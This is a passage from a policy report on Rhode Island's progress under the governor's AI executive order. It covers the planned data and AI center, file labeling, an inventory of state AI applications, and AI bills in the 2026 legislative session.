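The state hired the officer, Scott Gausland, in 2024. In March 2025, about a year after McKee signed the order, ETSS issued a request for proposals covering the center, a statewide data governance program and the Integrated Data System, which would let agencies share records. The winning firm would help define the center's "governance, membership, and operating model", catalog what agencies could already do with data, and work out which frameworks should apply to different uses of AI.

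Gausland chaired the committee that evaluated the bids. According to Tardiff's annual report for 2025, the committee included the heads of the state's two existing data systems and data specialists from the labor and education departments. Including them was sensible because each agency keeps control of its own data under the order, and agencies that disliked the new system could leave it largely empty. The report lists federal money among the project's funding sources.

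The state has been slow to choose a vendor. Tardiff's annual report gives the first quarter of 2026 as the target, but Ocean State Media reported that Tardiff said at the release of the action plan that the state hoped to make the award by the end of spring. The annual report is dated two days after the release, so ETSS probably wrote the passage earlier and did not update it. The state does not appear to have announced an award since.

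It is unclear whether the data and AI center exists yet. In late 2025 ETSS said it was still "working to establish" the center. Tardiff's account of how the division operates lists three centers of excellence, for cloud computing, "zero trust" security and low-code software, but none for data and AI. The state's page on the governor's 2030 plan, however, lists "Data and AI" among the centers in which the state has "invested". These accounts could all be accurate, since a state can spend money on a center before it opens.

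According to the same page, Results for America gave Rhode Island a gold certification, partly for its data governance and integrated data systems. That award probably reflects the two older systems, because ETSS was still choosing a firm to help build the new one.

### Where is the code of ethics?

More than two and a half years after Tardiff made the code of ethics his first priority, there is no obvious sign of it. In the second half of 2026, Rhode Island's online list of Department of Administration policies had no entry under "artificial intelligence", "code of ethics" or "generative AI".

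ETSS was working on policies at the time. The list includes at least 17 of its security policies dated June or July 2026, on subjects such as access control and supply-chain risk. The code could exist as an internal draft or under another name, but it is meant to guide state employees, and it cannot do that if they cannot find it.

The order also asked the AI center for a risk analysis. The State of Rhode Island list includes an ETSS risk assessment policy, but that policy dates from November 2022, more than a year before the order, and covers the security of state information systems in general.

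Tardiff's annual report suggests that the state had not finished its AI rules by the end of 2025. He wrote that ETSS would use the AI features in its vendors' products once the state's data was secure and "appropriate policies and controls are defined and implemented". A working group was preparing for wider use, with a target of "governed AI deployment" by the end of March 2026.

### Labeling files and deploying a chatbot

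ETSS has made more progress on the data itself. It has defined "data sensitivity labels" for emails and for documents stored in Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams. If a file has any label other than "Public", the system automatically adds protections and lets only authorized staff view it. ETSS plans to have software assign most labels based on each file's contents.

The labels matter for AI because an assistant that can search an employee's files may find a document that somebody shared too widely years ago. But a confidential file that the software mistakenly marks "Public" gets none of the extra protection.

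In September 2026 ETSS followed up with a *Data Classification Guideline*, which advises agencies on how to use the labeling tools. According to its description on the State of Rhode Island policy list, agencies that follow the guideline will have better "data sharing, analytics, and AI opportunities", but it "is not policy", so they are not required to follow it.

At the end of 2025, ETSS was also deploying Microsoft Copilot Chat, a general-purpose AI chatbot, to executive branch agencies. Tardiff's report lists the project as having no cost and does not credit it to the order. The state already used Microsoft's email and file storage, so it might well have adopted the chatbot without the order. The project could give more state employees access to AI than anything else in the report, but ETSS apparently began it without a published code of ethics.

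### Six applications with AI switched on

Tardiff's report ends with an inventory of AI in state software, which lists six applications where the state has turned AI on. The inventory gives their names and the kinds of AI they use, so the descriptions in the last column are based partly on what such products normally do.

| Application | Office | Kind of AI | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrc | Office of Cannabis Regulation | Natural language processing | Tracks legal cannabis from seed to sale |
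| CourtAlert | Legal Services | Natural language processing | Alerts lawyers to developments in court cases |
| AWS Chatbot | Division of Motor Vehicles | Natural language processing | Answers questions, presumably from drivers |
| IDEMIA credentialing | Division of Motor Vehicles | Computer vision; machine learning | Helps issue licenses and identity cards |
| Tax Customer Contact Center | Division of Taxation | Natural language processing | Handles taxpayers' inquiries |
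| Enhanced Taxpayer Compliance & Collections | Division of Taxation | Machine learning; generative AI | Helps enforce tax law and collect what people owe |

Natural language processing software works with human language, and computer vision software interprets images. Most of these uses look fairly routine. A wrong answer from the motor vehicle chatbot might send a driver on a wasted trip. The tax compliance system could do more harm if it influences whom the state investigates or how hard the state pursues a debt. The inventory does not show whether the system has that influence or whether an employee checks its results.

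A separate table in the inventory counts AI capabilities rather than applications. Its figures add up to eight capabilities switched on and 27 switched off, but the total of 35 does not mean the state has 35 AI applications. The eight belong to six applications, because the tax compliance system counts twice, once for machine learning and once for generative AI, and the license system also counts twice. The 27 that are off may belong to the same six applications, since no single kind of AI has a total above six.

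The inventory is probably incomplete. Tardiff's list of projects finished in 2025 includes Grammarly, a writing assistant, at both the human services and labor departments. The Rhode Island Department of Education (2025) names Grammarly as an example of an AI tool, but it is not among the six in the inventory. The inventory also defines "machine language", the binary code a processor runs, when it evidently means "machine learning". These faults are small, but they make the inventory a poor basis for judging how much AI the state uses.

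### Schools and worker training

The education department announced guidance on AI for schools in August 2025. The announcement quotes McKee but does not credit his order. The guidance is about classrooms, while the department's duties under the order concern worker training and college curriculums, so the guidance is probably a separate project.

According to the department, the guidance "isn't formal policy or regulations". A survey that informed it found that 20% of students already used AI tools, while only 6% of educators used AI regularly. Among educators and administrators, 78% had strong concerns about ethical use and 44% thought AI offered compelling educational opportunities. The department promised an AI advisory group and training for school districts, starting that school year. Training seems more urgent, since teachers who rarely use AI will struggle to supervise students' use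 of it.

There is less evidence of worker training. Rhode Island ETSS lists teaching state employees to use AI as one of the combined center's planned duties, so some of that training may have to wait for the center. It is unclear whether the labor department has offered AI courses through Real Jobs Rhode Island, as the order instructed.

### After the action plan

When the task force released its plan in January 2026, Langevin said the state had already started the AI center and a working group in the Department of Administration. Neither can therefore be a result of the plan.

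The governor's 2030 page lists the finished report as an achievement, but it does not name owners for the plan's four themes or mention a budget or site for AI-RI. It is unclear whether the state has funded AI-RI or set up the guidance body, or whether the task force has met since January. The education department's advisory group deals only with schools, so it could not serve as the guidance body.

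Some of the plan's effects would be hard to see from outside. For example, if a company took Henry's advice and trained its staff without waiting for the state, that training would not appear in a state budget or press release.

### What the legislature passed and what it left

On AI, the General Assembly has so far preferred narrow laws to broad ones.

A 2024 bill on algorithmic discrimination from Representative Jacquelyn Baginski would have restricted both developers of automated decision systems and the institutions using them. A House committee held it for "further study" and it did not advance, Rhode Island Current reported. Her bill on AI-generated election media passed the House but failed in the Senate.

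Representative John Lombardi's 2024 bill for an inventory of state AI did not become law either. In January 2026 he introduced a much broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026). It would have required the Department of Administration to publish an inventory every year, starting by the end of 2027. Each entry would have shown whether the system made or informed decisions, and whether the agency had assessed its likely impact before using it. The state's entry for its tax compliance system lacks this information.

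Lombardi's bill would have required agencies, starting in February 2028, to check any AI system for unlawful discrimination before introducing it. It covered the courts as well as the executive branch. It would also have created a permanent 13-member commission, including the attorney general, the public defender and four academic experts. The commission would have met at least six times a year and reported annually on where the state should and should not use AI, with cost estimates and a timeline.

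The inventory legislation failed, Castro (2026) reported in July in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*. A bill on employers' use of AI also failed, although it came closer to passing.

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Thomas Noret sponsored the employment bill. Gu argued in *Sen. Gu, Rep. Noret sponsor bill to regulate the use of AI*, a Rhode Island General Assembly (2026) press release, that employers were already using AI and electronic monitoring to discipline workers, sometimes because an algorithm had made a mistake. She wanted companies to disclose the monitoring, have a person oversee important decisions and give workers a chance to correct mistakes. Noret said the bill would keep people responsible for decisions about workers' livelihoods. The state's AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, supported the bill.

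Their case for a law is fairly strong, because workers suffer if the software their employer chooses is wrong. But the bill's requirements for employers would have been demanding. According to BillTrack50's *RI S2499* (2026), a summary of the version Gu introduced, companies would have needed an independent auditor to assess their AI systems. They could not have used facial or emotion recognition on their staff, and workers could have sued over violations. A small firm might have found the audits expensive.

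The Senate passed an amended version on 4 June by 32 votes to 5 (Rhode Island Senate, 2026). The House Labor Committee received it the next day and took no further action (LegiScan, *RI S2499*, 2026). The session ended on 11 June, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), so the House had less than a week to act. Lack of time was probably not the only problem, since the same committee had held the House version for further study in April (LegiScan, *RI H7767*, 2026).

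Published accounts of the bill's failure do not give the House's reasons. Henry's earlier preference for an advisory group over strict regulation is the closest thing to a response from the task force. Not all members shared that preference, and Senator Lou DiPalma co-sponsored the employment bill. He told Castro that legislators would fail if they expected to keep pace with technology, but still had to put in safeguards "to ensure people are not harmed". Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, was more skeptical. He had not seen the state's technology bills have much impact and thought Rhode Island "always seems to be late to the game".

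McKee did sign three AI laws after the session, and each concerns a specific use:

- Platforms that offer AI "companions" must have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.
- AI may not practice therapy, and clinicians may not use it to interpret emotions or create treatment plans. They can still use it for administrative work.
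- Health care providers must tell patients when AI is documenting a visit.

Castro does not connect any of these laws to the action plan. Another bill, to regulate how health insurers use AI in coverage and claims, passed the Senate unanimously but did not pass the House. Its sponsor, Senator Linda Ujifusa, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

### A new governor

Governor-elect Helena Foulkes does not appear to have said what she will do with McKee's order. Donnis reported after the election that her focus was affordability. When she named her transition committee, she listed its areas of work as housing, energy, jobs, transportation, schools, public safety, health care and help for people in need, and did not include AI (Ahlquist 2026, *Governor-elect Foulkes names Leadership Transition Committee focused on getting results*).

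However, two of the committee's members, DiPalma and Patrick Crowley, the AFL-CIO president who backed the employment bill, have taken positions on AI. They could raise the subject in November and December, when the committee is due to make its recommendations. Their presence does not show that Foulkes agrees with them. She has also asked the public for ideas. Ahlquist (2026) reported in *Governor-elect Foulkes holds her first of four (five?) listening sessions* that residents had sent more than 1,200 through her transition website by late November.

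Even if Foulkes leaves the order in force, the task force's membership could change a good deal, because nine of its 24 original members were state officials and new governors usually bring in some of their own agency heads.

If she rescinds the order, much of the technical work could continue without the task force. According to the Rhode Island Governor's Office text of the order, a state law established ETSS, so the director of administration could presumably keep Gausland's post, continue labeling files and hire a vendor without an executive order. The code of ethics is more vulnerable because only the order seems to require the state to write one.
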